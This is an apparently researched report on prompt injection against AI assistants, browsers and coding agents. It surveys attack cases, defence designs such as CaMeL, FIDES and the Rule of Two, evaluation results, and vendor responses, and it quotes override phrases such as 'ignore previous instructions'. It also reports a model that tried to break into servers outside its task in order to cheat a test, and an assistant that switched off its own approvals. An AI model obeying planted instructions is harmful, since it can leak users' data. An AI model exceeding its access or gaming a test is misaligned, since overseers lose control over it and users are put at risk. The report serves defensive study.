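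In June 2026, LayerX tricked all six AI browser tools it tested into leaking sensitive data by convincing them they were playing a game with its own rules. Horne (2026) reported in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* that most of the vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of the month. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described attacks through browser extensions on agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, and on Claude in Chrome.

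OpenAI's strictest protection, Lockdown Mode, is optional. Introduced for organisations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June, it disables features that an attacker could use to send data out. When it is on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off Deep Research, Agent Mode and images in answers. An organisation's administrators can still allow chosen apps, which may again give an attacker a way to send data out.

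For anyone who turns it on, Lockdown Mode's limits hold even if the model obeys planted text, though the text could still distort an answer. OpenAI says in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) that most users do not need the mode, and recommends it for people such as executives and security teams. Everyone else sees an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features, including some in Codex, and decides whether to use them. OpenAI acknowledges that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address the risks, and plans to remove each label when it thinks they do. People cannot use Lockdown Mode while an agent works in their browser, so those most exposed to these attacks have to rely on the other safeguards.

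## The advice to limit what a model can do instead of filtering what it reads

Lockdown Mode limits what a model can do. Security researchers had recommended this kind of defence since early 2023, more consistently than any other. Training a model to resist planted text, or filtering the text before the model reads it, makes each attack less likely to work, but an attacker can keep trying. Restricting the model's permissions limits the damage when an attack works. Vendors largely agreed in principle, but such restrictions also stop a model from doing useful things, and few products adopted them in full.

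### Willison's two models

Eleven days after his April 2023 warning about email assistants, Willison (2023) suggested how to build a safer one in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. His design uses two language models. The privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools, but it never sees text from outside. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, carries data between them. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the process goes like this:

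1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name $VAR1 and gives the model only the name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the result as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model requests that $VAR2 appear on the screen, and the controller displays the summary.

An instruction in the email to delete the whole inbox would reach only the quarantined model, which cannot delete anything. As the one exception to this separation, Willison allowed the controller to show the privileged model an answer that software can check, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

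He called his own solution "pretty bad". It would be complicated to build, and one programming mistake that let outside text through to the privileged model would undo its protection. An attacker could also use the summary to trick the user, for example into pasting an encoded copy of their email into the attacker's website.

### CaMeL

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found a flaw that Willison had missed and published a system, CaMeL, to address it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) illustrates the flaw with a request to send Bob a document he asked for at a meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model must not read the notes, so the quarantined model extracts both. An attacker who has planted text in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different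 address, and the privileged model will then send the document there without seeing the address.

CaMeL keeps the two models, but the privileged one writes a complete program before either model reads any outside text. An interpreter, again ordinary software, runs the program. It tracks where each piece of data came from and checks tool calls against a policy. Willison's example is a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

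1. **Plan.** The privileged model sees only the request. In a restricted version of Python, it writes a program that fetches the last email, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and sends a reminder to that address.
2. **Label.** The interpreter fetches the email and records that it came from an untrusted source.
3. **Extract.** The quarantined model reads the email and returns an answer, which must have the form of an email address. The address inherits the email's label.
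4. **Check.** The policy allows the program to send email only to trusted recipients. If the user's settings list the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, CaMeL can ask the user.

If the email contains planted instructions to forward the user's password resets, the program won't forward them, because none of its steps searches for them. If the planted text replaces Bob's address with the attacker's, the quarantined model may well return the attacker's address, but the policy holds the message until the user approves it, which an inattentive user might still do. However, CaMeL does not ask about familiar recipients, so users have fewer requests to read than if they had to approve every email.

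The CaMeL paper acknowledged that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and that users can tire of approving actions. Willison was nervous about this because, after two decades working on application security, he still found Amazon's cloud permission settings confusing. But he called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that did not just add more AI.

### What CaMeL costs

Researchers often test such designs on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated workplaces with 97 tasks involving email, Slack messages, travel bookings and banking. Each of its 629 test cases pairs one of these tasks with an attacker's goal. Software checks what the agent changed, such as whether money moved, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge. The undefended agents tested in 2024 completed fewer than 66 per cent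 of the tasks when nobody attacked them. Attacks succeeded against the best of them in less than 25 per cent of cases, and adding a detector reduced this to 8 per cent.

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but it uses many more tokens than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested both on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found that, for the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

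Limiting what a model can do may also mean that it completes far fewer tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a test on newly generated cases in which attacks succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time against an undefended agent and 2.5 per cent against CaMeL. But CaMeL completed only 27.5 per cent of the tasks, while one of the filters completed 90 per cent and let through 7.5 per cent of the attacks. The rates are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests a test of only about 40 cases, so the difference in security between CaMeL and the filter could be two attacks. The difference in tasks completed is much too large to be explained by the small number of cases.

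Part of the problem is that CaMeL has to plan before it reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that the privileged model must write code to process a tool's output without having seen any, so every tool needs a full description of what it returns. Writing these descriptions is a modest, one-time job, but a screen is harder to plan for because it changes with every click. In the design from *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the privileged model writes a program with branches for what the screen might show, and a quarantined model looks at the screenshots. A misleading screen could presumably still send the program down the wrong branch, although the design includes checks for this.

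Some requests, such as "do whatever Julia's email asks", leave the agent almost nothing to plan because the user wants it to take instructions from an email. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) call such requests "action-open" and found that attacks on existing defences succeeded much more often with them than with requests that named the action. CaMeL could refuse these requests or ask the user about each step, but either would make the assistant much less convenient.

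Microsoft's researchers got better results from a more flexible system called FIDES, which also labels data but lets the agent plan as it goes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo and completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o. Some attacks succeeded without those policies, so the labels protected users only when a policy acted on them.

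### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The filter that completed 90 per cent of its tasks looks like the better choice unless attackers learn to get around it. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere studied how easily attackers could get around twelve published defences (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). In the original tests of most of these defences, attacks had succeeded at rates near zero, but those tests used fixed lists of attacks or automated attacks that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues used programs that repeatedly tried an attack, observed the result and revised the text. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

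The defences against prompt injection failed in much the same way:

- **Prompt wording.** One defence marks which text to trust, and another repeats the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both.
- **Training.** For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent.
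- **Filters.** Adaptive attacks beat three of the four detectors more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71 per cent of the time.
- **Hidden tests.** MELON runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for tool calls that happen both times, since these probably came from planted text. Attacks succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent once the attacking program had details of how MELON worked.

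On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human attackers between them succeeded in every scenario.

These are worst-case figures. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and the programs that attacked the filters received each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker would rarely see. But when Ma and colleagues told their attacker only whether each attempt had worked, PIGuard's failure rate on a GPT-4o-mini agent still rose from zero to 28 per cent. Of the five defences they tested that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on that agent, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, remained effective.

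Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, none of which worked by limiting the agent's permissions. Their results are therefore strong evidence against relying on a model to recognise attacks, but they are not direct evidence about CaMeL. Five of the researchers had also worked on CaMeL.

### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

CaMeL tries to secure an assistant that handles many kinds of task. In June 2025, researchers from universities and companies including IBM and Google suggested building narrower agents instead. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubted that general-purpose agents could offer reliable guarantees while they depended on current language models. Their principle was that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They described six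 ways to apply it:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Rewrite the schedule that an assistant emails to the user's boss |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a simple answer, such as yes or no | Get a file wrongly counted as an invoice |
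| Dual model | Willison's design | Change a value, such as Bob's address |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change the text that the program sends |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Plant text in the data behind the reply |

The simplest patterns suit products with a narrow job, such as a customer service chatbot that can only send people to the right page. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worked through ten possible products, and they applied only one of the six patterns, the dual model, to a coding agent.

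Meta's Rule of Two, published that October, is easier for a developer to check. It lets an unsupervised agent do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. Meta gives the example of a research assistant that can browse anywhere and fill in forms, but uses a browser with no saved logins. An internal coding agent can change production systems but reads only material from approved authors. An agent can also switch from one pair to another during a session, for example by browsing the web and then losing its outside connection before it opens internal files.

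The rule offers weaker protection in cases like Meta's travel assistant, which reads web pages, knows the user's private details and makes bookings. The assistant seems to have all three properties, but Meta counts only two because a person confirms each booking and the assistant opens only web addresses from trusted sources. Much of the protection then depends on the user's confirmation. Meta acknowledges that people may confirm without checking, and that the rule is a poor fit for agents that work in the background when nobody is available to confirm.

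### The case for training the model

Limits on actions do not stop some attacks. When an agent emails the user's schedule to their boss, a fixed plan can ensure that the email goes to the right person, but it cannot stop a planted calendar entry from changing what the email says. A model trained to ignore the planted text would prevent this. Training can also protect people whose software has no carefully written policies, and it leaves the agent free to change its plan.

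In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, published in April 2024, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued for training models to prioritize some instructions over others. They compared existing models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow a ranking of instructions like the one now in OpenAI's Model Spec, with tool output at the bottom. The model was trained to follow both a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked instruction when they were compatible. When they conflicted, it was trained to answer as if it had never seen the lower one, or to refuse if it could not proceed. Ignoring all lower-ranked instructions would have made the model safer but much less helpful.

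Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63 per cent, and by up to 34 per cent on types of attack that the researchers had left out of training. The model also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues thought more data would solve this problem. They also wrote that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked on its models. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, found no noticeable loss of general ability, a common worry about such training. A large set of attacks written for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92 per cent of the time on that model and 18 per cent on Gemini 2.5. The researchers then let the attacks adapt to the new model. The most effective method succeeded 53.6 per cent of the time in an email test, down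 from 99.8 per cent, but still succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time in a calendar test. Adding a warning to the prompt cut the calendar figure to 6.2 per cent.

Shi and colleagues considered training necessary but not sufficient, and recommended combining it with a system such as CaMeL. Four of them had helped develop CaMeL, so the two approaches share some supporters. The case for training has become stronger since 2025, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost every attack in its 2026 tests of Claude Code. But Rehberger soon reported an attack that usually worked on Claude Opus 5, so a very low attack success rate in a vendor's test still does not show what a skilled attacker can achieve.

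### What vendors had adopted by late 2026

Microsoft came closest to adopting the full design, though only in tools for developers. In May 2026 it added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts issues on GitHub. An attacker plants an issue with instructions to read a file of passwords and post the contents publicly. The agent may read the file, but FIDES then treats everything the agent has read so far as private, and the tool for posting comments accepts only public data. FIDES can also hide the issue from the main model and give it to a quarantined one.

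Developers have to turn FIDES on and label their data sources. If they forget to label a tool, FIDES treats its output as trusted and public, which could let an attack through.

GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has an experimental version of the same system. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* explains how the system would stop the 2025 attack in which a public issue exposed private repositories. The labels can also prevent accidental leaks. If Alex's agent has read one email restricted to Alex and Priya and another restricted to Alex and Marco, only Alex may see a reply based on both, so the agent cannot send Marco the sales figures from Priya's email without asking. Copilot CLI does not yet enforce such rules for all tools or for MCP servers other than GitHub's.

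Other products had adopted parts of the idea:

- **Chrome's agent** keeps web content away from the components that approve its actions and sites, but the model that plans the work still reads web pages.
- **Google Workspace Studio**, which automates office tasks, gives each automation its own narrow permissions. One that sends email cannot open the owner's Drive files, according to Google, but a hijacked one could still misuse Gmail.
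- **Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform**, Google's service for companies, compares each proposed tool call with the user's intent and with rules in plain language, as UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* reports. Such rules need interpretation, so this check is probably less predictable than CaMeL's.
- **ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode** removes tools, but only for those who turn it on.

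Vendors also passed the researchers' advice on to their customers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to keep each agent's tasks within permitted bounds. A Google reference design puts three layers of security outside the model, including a gateway that checks actions against fixed rules, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*.

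From the start, GitHub limited what agents could do in Agentic Workflows, which runs them automatically on a project. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says the company wanted these agents to have no access to secrets such as login tokens. InfoQ (2026) reported that the agents can only read by default and must make any changes through a controlled output, such as a pull request or a comment. According to Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, Noma Security's GitLost attack got past these limits because the agent also had permission to read private repositories and post public comments.

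## How the predictions compare with measured attacks and recorded harm

Few products adopted these limits in full, so the forecasts made from 2021 to 2023 have had a realistic test. Researchers have since made most of the predicted attacks work on deployed products. There is much less evidence that criminals use these attacks.

### Scoring the early forecasts

The scores below distinguish four outcomes: an attack worked in a laboratory, researchers showed it on a live product, criminals used it on real victims, or nobody has seen it. Each score is based on the best-documented case, so it doesn't account for thefts that nobody noticed. Some forecasts were about trends or vendors' decisions, and for those "partly seen" is sometimes the fairest score.

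| Forecast | Outcome | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Web access gets riskier with capability (Nakano and colleagues, 2021) | Partly seen | A recent model attacked systems outside its task, but its successor did not |
| A 99 per cent defence still fails (Willison, 2022) | Live product | Rehberger beat Claude Code's auto mode in August 2026, after hired testers had failed |
| Data theft (Greshake and colleagues, 2023) | Live product | ChatGPT sent an email summary to an outside server in May 2023 |
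| Fraud (Greshake and colleagues, 2023) | Live product | Bing Chat posed as a Microsoft employee and asked for card details |
| Self-spreading attacks (Greshake and colleagues, 2023) | Laboratory | A test assistant emailed the attack to everyone in a simulated address book |
| Persistence (Greshake and colleagues, 2023) | Live product | ZombieAgent survived in ChatGPT's memory in 2025 |
| Remote control (Greshake and colleagues, 2023) | Live product | A hijacked OpenClaw agent took orders from a server in February 2026 |
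| Better models follow planted text more reliably (Greshake and colleagues, 2023) | Not seen | Newer models generally resist the same attacks better |
| Bing becomes less useful for the sake of security (Greshake, 2023) | Partly seen | Microsoft stopped it reading pages on one hosting service |
| Labelling text helps to solve injection (OpenAI, 2023) | Partly seen | Models resist far more attacks, but not all |
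| Email assistants obey strangers (Willison, 2023) | Live product | Superhuman's assistant could submit dozens of emails to an attacker's form |
| Plugins become dangerous in combination (Willison, 2023) | Live product | WebPilot and Zapier leaked an email five weeks later |
| Risks grow with the number of users (Frase, 2023) | Undecided | Planted text has become more common, but that is not a count of incidents |

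None of these scores is based on a confirmed crime, though two cases came close. At Cline, planted text very probably helped a stranger publish an unauthorised release, but the stranger was most likely a bug hunter, and the release installed a harmless program. Criminals published malicious skills on ClawHub, but the agents' owners had installed them on purpose.

Data theft reached a real product about three months after the forecast. Self-spreading attacks have occurred only in experiments. ZombieAgent was not an exception, because Radware's server, rather than the agent, emailed the next victims. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites a report by Adversa AI that OpenAI's testers got agents in simulated environments to copy an attack into email replies, files and Slack posts. This was a more complete version of the 2023 experiment.

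The WebGPT forecast is harder to score because it concerned models misusing web access on their own, with no attacker involved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company tightened its controls on training and testing after an incident that centred on difficult hacking exercises and involved Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test in which a model could cheat by breaking into servers outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, made a serious attempt in 55.4 per cent of the hardest cases. GPT-6 Astra, which is more capable, never tried. Capability clearly matters, since WebGPT could not have broken into anything, but the difference between the two GPT models shows that training matters too.

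### The 2026 competition

One large public measurement comes from a three-week competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, and sponsored by AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 attempts (3.2 per cent) succeeded.

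In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent had an ordinary task and the attacker could plant text in one place, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, the text had to make the agent do something harmful without mentioning it in its answer to the user. For example, a user asks whether any emails are urgent, and the planted text tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Software checked what the agent did, and a language model judged whether the answer revealed the attack.

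Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model, with 0.5 per cent of attack attempts succeeding. The rate was 1.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8 for Kimi K2, and 8.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable. Even so, at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. A stranger sending an email would know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But they counted as failures all attempts that participants did not submit for judging. Participants also had only one turn with the agent, so the rates don't cover attackers who plant something, watch the reply and then plant something else.

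The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks often failed when repeated on the same model, although on the Claude and GPT models they worked again at least half the time. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. Someone who can beat the strongest model can therefore beat most of the others with little extra effort. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

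These results count against the forecast that better models would follow planted instructions more reliably. Models that scored higher on a hard science exam were slightly less vulnerable, though the correlation was so weak that it could be due to chance. When the researchers reran the old attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. However, Greshake and colleagues were describing models without added defences. Companies now train their models to resist injection before release, so outsiders can't easily test the effect of greater capability alone.

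### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about newer models

Both companies have since released models that do much better, although the size of the improvement depends on who writes the attacks.

OpenAI trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red, using about as much computing power as some of the largest late-stage training runs for its main models. It then trained those models to resist GPT-Red's attacks. In OpenAI's own test of indirect injection, the failure rate fell from 3.77 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold improvement. OpenAI also reports a test on 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its 2026 competitions. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent, only about a threefold improvement.

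The two tests count different things, so the ratios are not strictly comparable. But the internal test also used GPT-Red, and a model usually does best against the kind of attacker it trained with, so the Gray Swan figure is probably the better guide to how well Astra would resist an unfamiliar kind of attacker.

In 2023 OpenAI hoped that labels on text would help to mitigate or even solve injection. Backed by several years of training, the labels have clearly helped to mitigate it. In tests where a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions, Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of the time. But injection is not solved, since Astra still fails 8.5 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. Other models in the GPT-6 family are weaker. Cross gives failure rates of 2.87 per cent for GPT-6 Sol and 4.20 per cent for GPT-6 Luna, about 14 and 20 times Astra's, though these figures come second-hand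 from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's documentation.

Anthropic's models have improved too. On a Gray Swan test that also allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* described Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark. Opus 5 also had a perfect score across the 129 browser scenarios tested for the wider release of Claude for Chrome, which is still compatible with failure in about 2 per cent of similar scenarios.

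### Why a low rate can still matter

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1 per cent per attempt, that chance is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 95 per cent after 300. Even at Astra's internal rate of 0.21 per cent, it reaches 50 per cent after about 330 attempts.

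Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can exaggerate badly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how that model fared in a Gray Swan test of very strong attacks:

| Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The most likely reason is that scenarios differ. An attacker gets through quickly in some and fails a hundred times in others, so extra attempts add less and less. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern when it operated a computer. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. The formula predicts almost certain success within 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

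Other factors can make the assumption wrong in either direction. A vendor may notice a run of failed attacks and block the rest, or an attacker may learn from each failure. In the 2026 competition, successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate, which suggests that participants neither ran out of ideas nor got much better with practice.

Whether the attempts succeed independently matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which victim falls for the trick. Someone who emails 10,000 assistants, each with a 1 per cent chance of obeying, will succeed 100 times on average. The average stays the same if the outcomes are linked, for example because all the assistants run the same model, but the email is then more likely to fail almost everywhere or to work on a very large number of people at once.

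### What people plant on the open web

All these tests used attacks written for the purpose. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, April 2026) looked for attacks already on public websites. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 web archive for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions". After reviewing the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one in 124,000. Adding results from two indexes of internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

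Some injections had more than one aim, so the numbers below add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Return a list of random numbers |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | Do not train on this content |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
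| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | Treat this page as the authoritative source |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

Four of the 13 attempted thefts targeted secrets, and the other nine targeted only the developer's hidden instructions. Another 157 injections, which the researchers classed as disruption, contained commands such as deleting a database. Most of the rest look like protests or defences by website owners who dislike AI companies collecting their content. In the web archive, about four in five injections came from the site's own operator.

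The study also confirms Willison's smaller prediction that companies would hide instructions asking AI search engines to favour their products. The researchers found 1,040 injections that promoted products or other content, though on only 35 sites.

Few of the injections would have achieved much. The researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, and the models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6 per cent). Small models followed it most often, especially when they received the page as plain text, without the formatting that shows which parts are hidden. In six runs, the model recognised the attack but still followed it.

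However, a web archive contains no emails, shared documents or pages behind a login, which are where researchers planted their text for EchoLeak and several other serious demonstrations. It would also miss planted text that a site shows only to AI agents, and the search would miss most injections in other languages or with unfamiliar wording. The 13 cases show that indiscriminate data theft through public web pages was rare in late 2025, but they provide little evidence about targeted attacks.

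### Signs of criminal use by mid-2026

Khodayari and Acharya cite a Google analysis that found a 32 per cent increase in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. They also cite a Palo Alto Networks report of disguised injections in the company's own internet data. Both suggest that more people were attempting these attacks, which fits Frase's forecast, but finding planted instructions doesn't show that anyone was harmed. A three-month rise also can't show how closely the risk follows the number of users.

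The clearest criminal activity was on ClawHub, where Unit 42 found malicious skills. Two of them, the commission scheme and the cryptocurrency scheme, relied on instructions to the agent instead of malware. They resemble the fraud that Greshake and colleagues predicted, except that the criminals only had to use a decades-old method, getting an owner to install something.

### Why the incident counts are low

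OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published its latest list for language model applications on 4 August 2026. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, but Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that it would not have made the top ten by recorded incidents alone. Misinformation ranked seventh, although it is among the most common problems by incident count.

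OWASP argues in its report that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." This is plausible for 2026, when the best models resist nearly all attacks in their makers' tests. It is less plausible for 2023, when attacks on Bing Chat often succeeded at the first attempt and ChatGPT's image leak stayed open for more than eight months. Yet Rehberger's reports from that period describe demonstrations and no thefts. Fewer people had connected an assistant to their email then, so there was also less to steal. Some targets were still weak in June 2026, when LayerX successfully attacked six AI browser tools.

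Under-reporting must account for some of the gap. The competition produced thousands of attacks that left no clue in the agent's answer, and a victim of ShadowLeak would have seen nothing on the screen or in an employer's network records. Someone who discovers a leak may also classify it by its effect rather than its cause. OWASP has a separate category for the disclosure of sensitive information, which ranks second, and practitioners' fears about it closely match the recorded incidents. Some of those leaks may have begun with planted text. But under-reporting could be used to explain any low number, so the explanation needs supporting evidence, and the little evidence from vendors suggests otherwise. Microsoft, which probably had useful logs, said that EchoLeak had affected no customers.

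The explanation that criminals have easier options fits the record best. ClawHavoc robbed people with a fake software prerequisite, and the person who tampered with Amazon Q used a badly protected access token. Cross describes a $40 million theft from the cryptocurrency company Step Finance in January 2026, in which the attackers broke into executives' devices and no AI agent was involved. An injection has to reach the right assistant, with the right tools connected, in words that work on that model. A thief who can get the same money with a phishing email has little reason to try one. But injection becomes more worthwhile as more people give agents access to their money and accounts.

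Some of the warnings were exaggerated, at least about how soon the harm would come. Nothing in OWASP's incident counts resembles the "disaster" that Tramèr expected in April 2023. Many later warnings came from companies that sell protection, and the tests behind them often gave attackers information that an outsider would lack. But researchers' detailed forecasts were mostly about which attacks would work, and vendors confirmed many of them by reproducing the flaws and fixing them. Practitioners can also reasonably rank a threat first because it is expensive to defend against, even if it rarely succeeds.

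Vendors could do the most to establish whether the defences are stopping criminals or whether few criminals have tried. OpenAI's check on web addresses, for example, gives the company a record of suspicious requests from ChatGPT. Outsiders could tell which explanation is right if vendors published how many attacks they saw on real users and how many got through.

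## Why some warnings were acted on and others were not

Vendors faced little pressure from recorded thefts, so they decided what to change report by report, and their responses varied widely. The table covers 26 warnings, 22 from outsiders and four from the developers. Its grades follow the response scale: 1 is no change, 2 a caution to users, 3 a patch for the reported route, 4 a general control, and 5 a feature withheld, delayed or withdrawn.

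In a recent case, Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word copy them into the next document it worked on, which then spread the attack further. Microsoft had 144 days' notice, but Willison reported in July 2026 that no fix covered the whole class of attack. Greshake and colleagues had forecast this kind of self-spreading attack, and Måløy's finding moved it from the laboratory to a live product.

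| Warning | Date | First response | General control | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT and web forms (OpenAI's own) | December 2021 | Left forms out | Browser could not submit anything | 5 |
| Overriding GPT-3's instructions | May 2022 | Confirmed receipt | None | 1 |
| Hidden text on Bing Chat | March 2023 | Cautioned users, blocked one host | None | 2 and 3 |
| Image leak in Bing Chat | April 2023 | Acknowledged | None | 3 |
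| Image leak in ChatGPT | April 2023 | "Won't fix" | Public-address rule, 2026 | 1, then 3, then 4 |
| Zapier plugin | May 2023 | Zapier required confirmation | Zapier's plugin only | 4 |
| Chat with Code plugin | Mid-2023 | Little feedback | None for other plugins | 1, then 5 |
| Review of the plugin store | 2023 | Saw no risk to "the platform" | None | 1 |
| Plugin installation flaw | July 2023 | Fixed within eight months | None | 3 |
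| Image leak in Claude | July 2023 | Validated in six days | None | 3 |
| Image leak in Vertex AI | August 2023 | Accepted in 22 minutes | No working links or images | 4 |
| Claude's computer use (Anthropic's own) | October 2024 | Advised developers to isolate it | None | 2 |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | Tried a fix in April | Optional limits on outside email | 3 and 4 |
| MCP tool poisoning | April 2025 | No new rule in the specification | None | 1 |
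| GitHub's MCP server | May 2025 | Password scan in August | Optional Lockdown mode | 3, then 4 |
| ShadowLeak | June 2025 | Fixed without telling the finder | Public-address rule, 2026 | 3, then 4 |
| Copilot switching off its approvals | June 2025 | Reproduced | Confirmations in VS Code | 3 and 4 |
| Filenames in Copilot Chat | July 2025 | Declined to fix | None | 1 |
| Comet | July 2025 | Partial fix in two days | None | 3 |
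| Claude for Chrome (Anthropic's own) | August 2025 | Limited the pilot to 1,000 users | Blocked some kinds of site | 5 |
| Antigravity | November 2025 | Listed "known issues" | None at launch | 1 |
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI's own) | December 2025 | Retrained the agent | Training against whole families of attack | 4 |
| Cline | January 2026 | No reply | Removed the automated system | 1, then 5 |
| ClawHub skills | January 2026 | Added a report button | Scan of every skill | Between 3 and 4 |
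| Self-copying text in Word | About March 2026 | No complete fix in 144 days | None | 3 at most |
| Faked clicks in Claude's extension | May 2026 | Closed as already tracked | None by mid-July | 1 |

Six of the 22 outside warnings led to no change. Only two led the vendor to withdraw something, both after publicity. Two of the four internal warnings led the developer to hold something back before launch, when no customers relied on it yet. But Anthropic knew about prompt injection when it released computer use, and chose to caution developers rather than hold the feature back.

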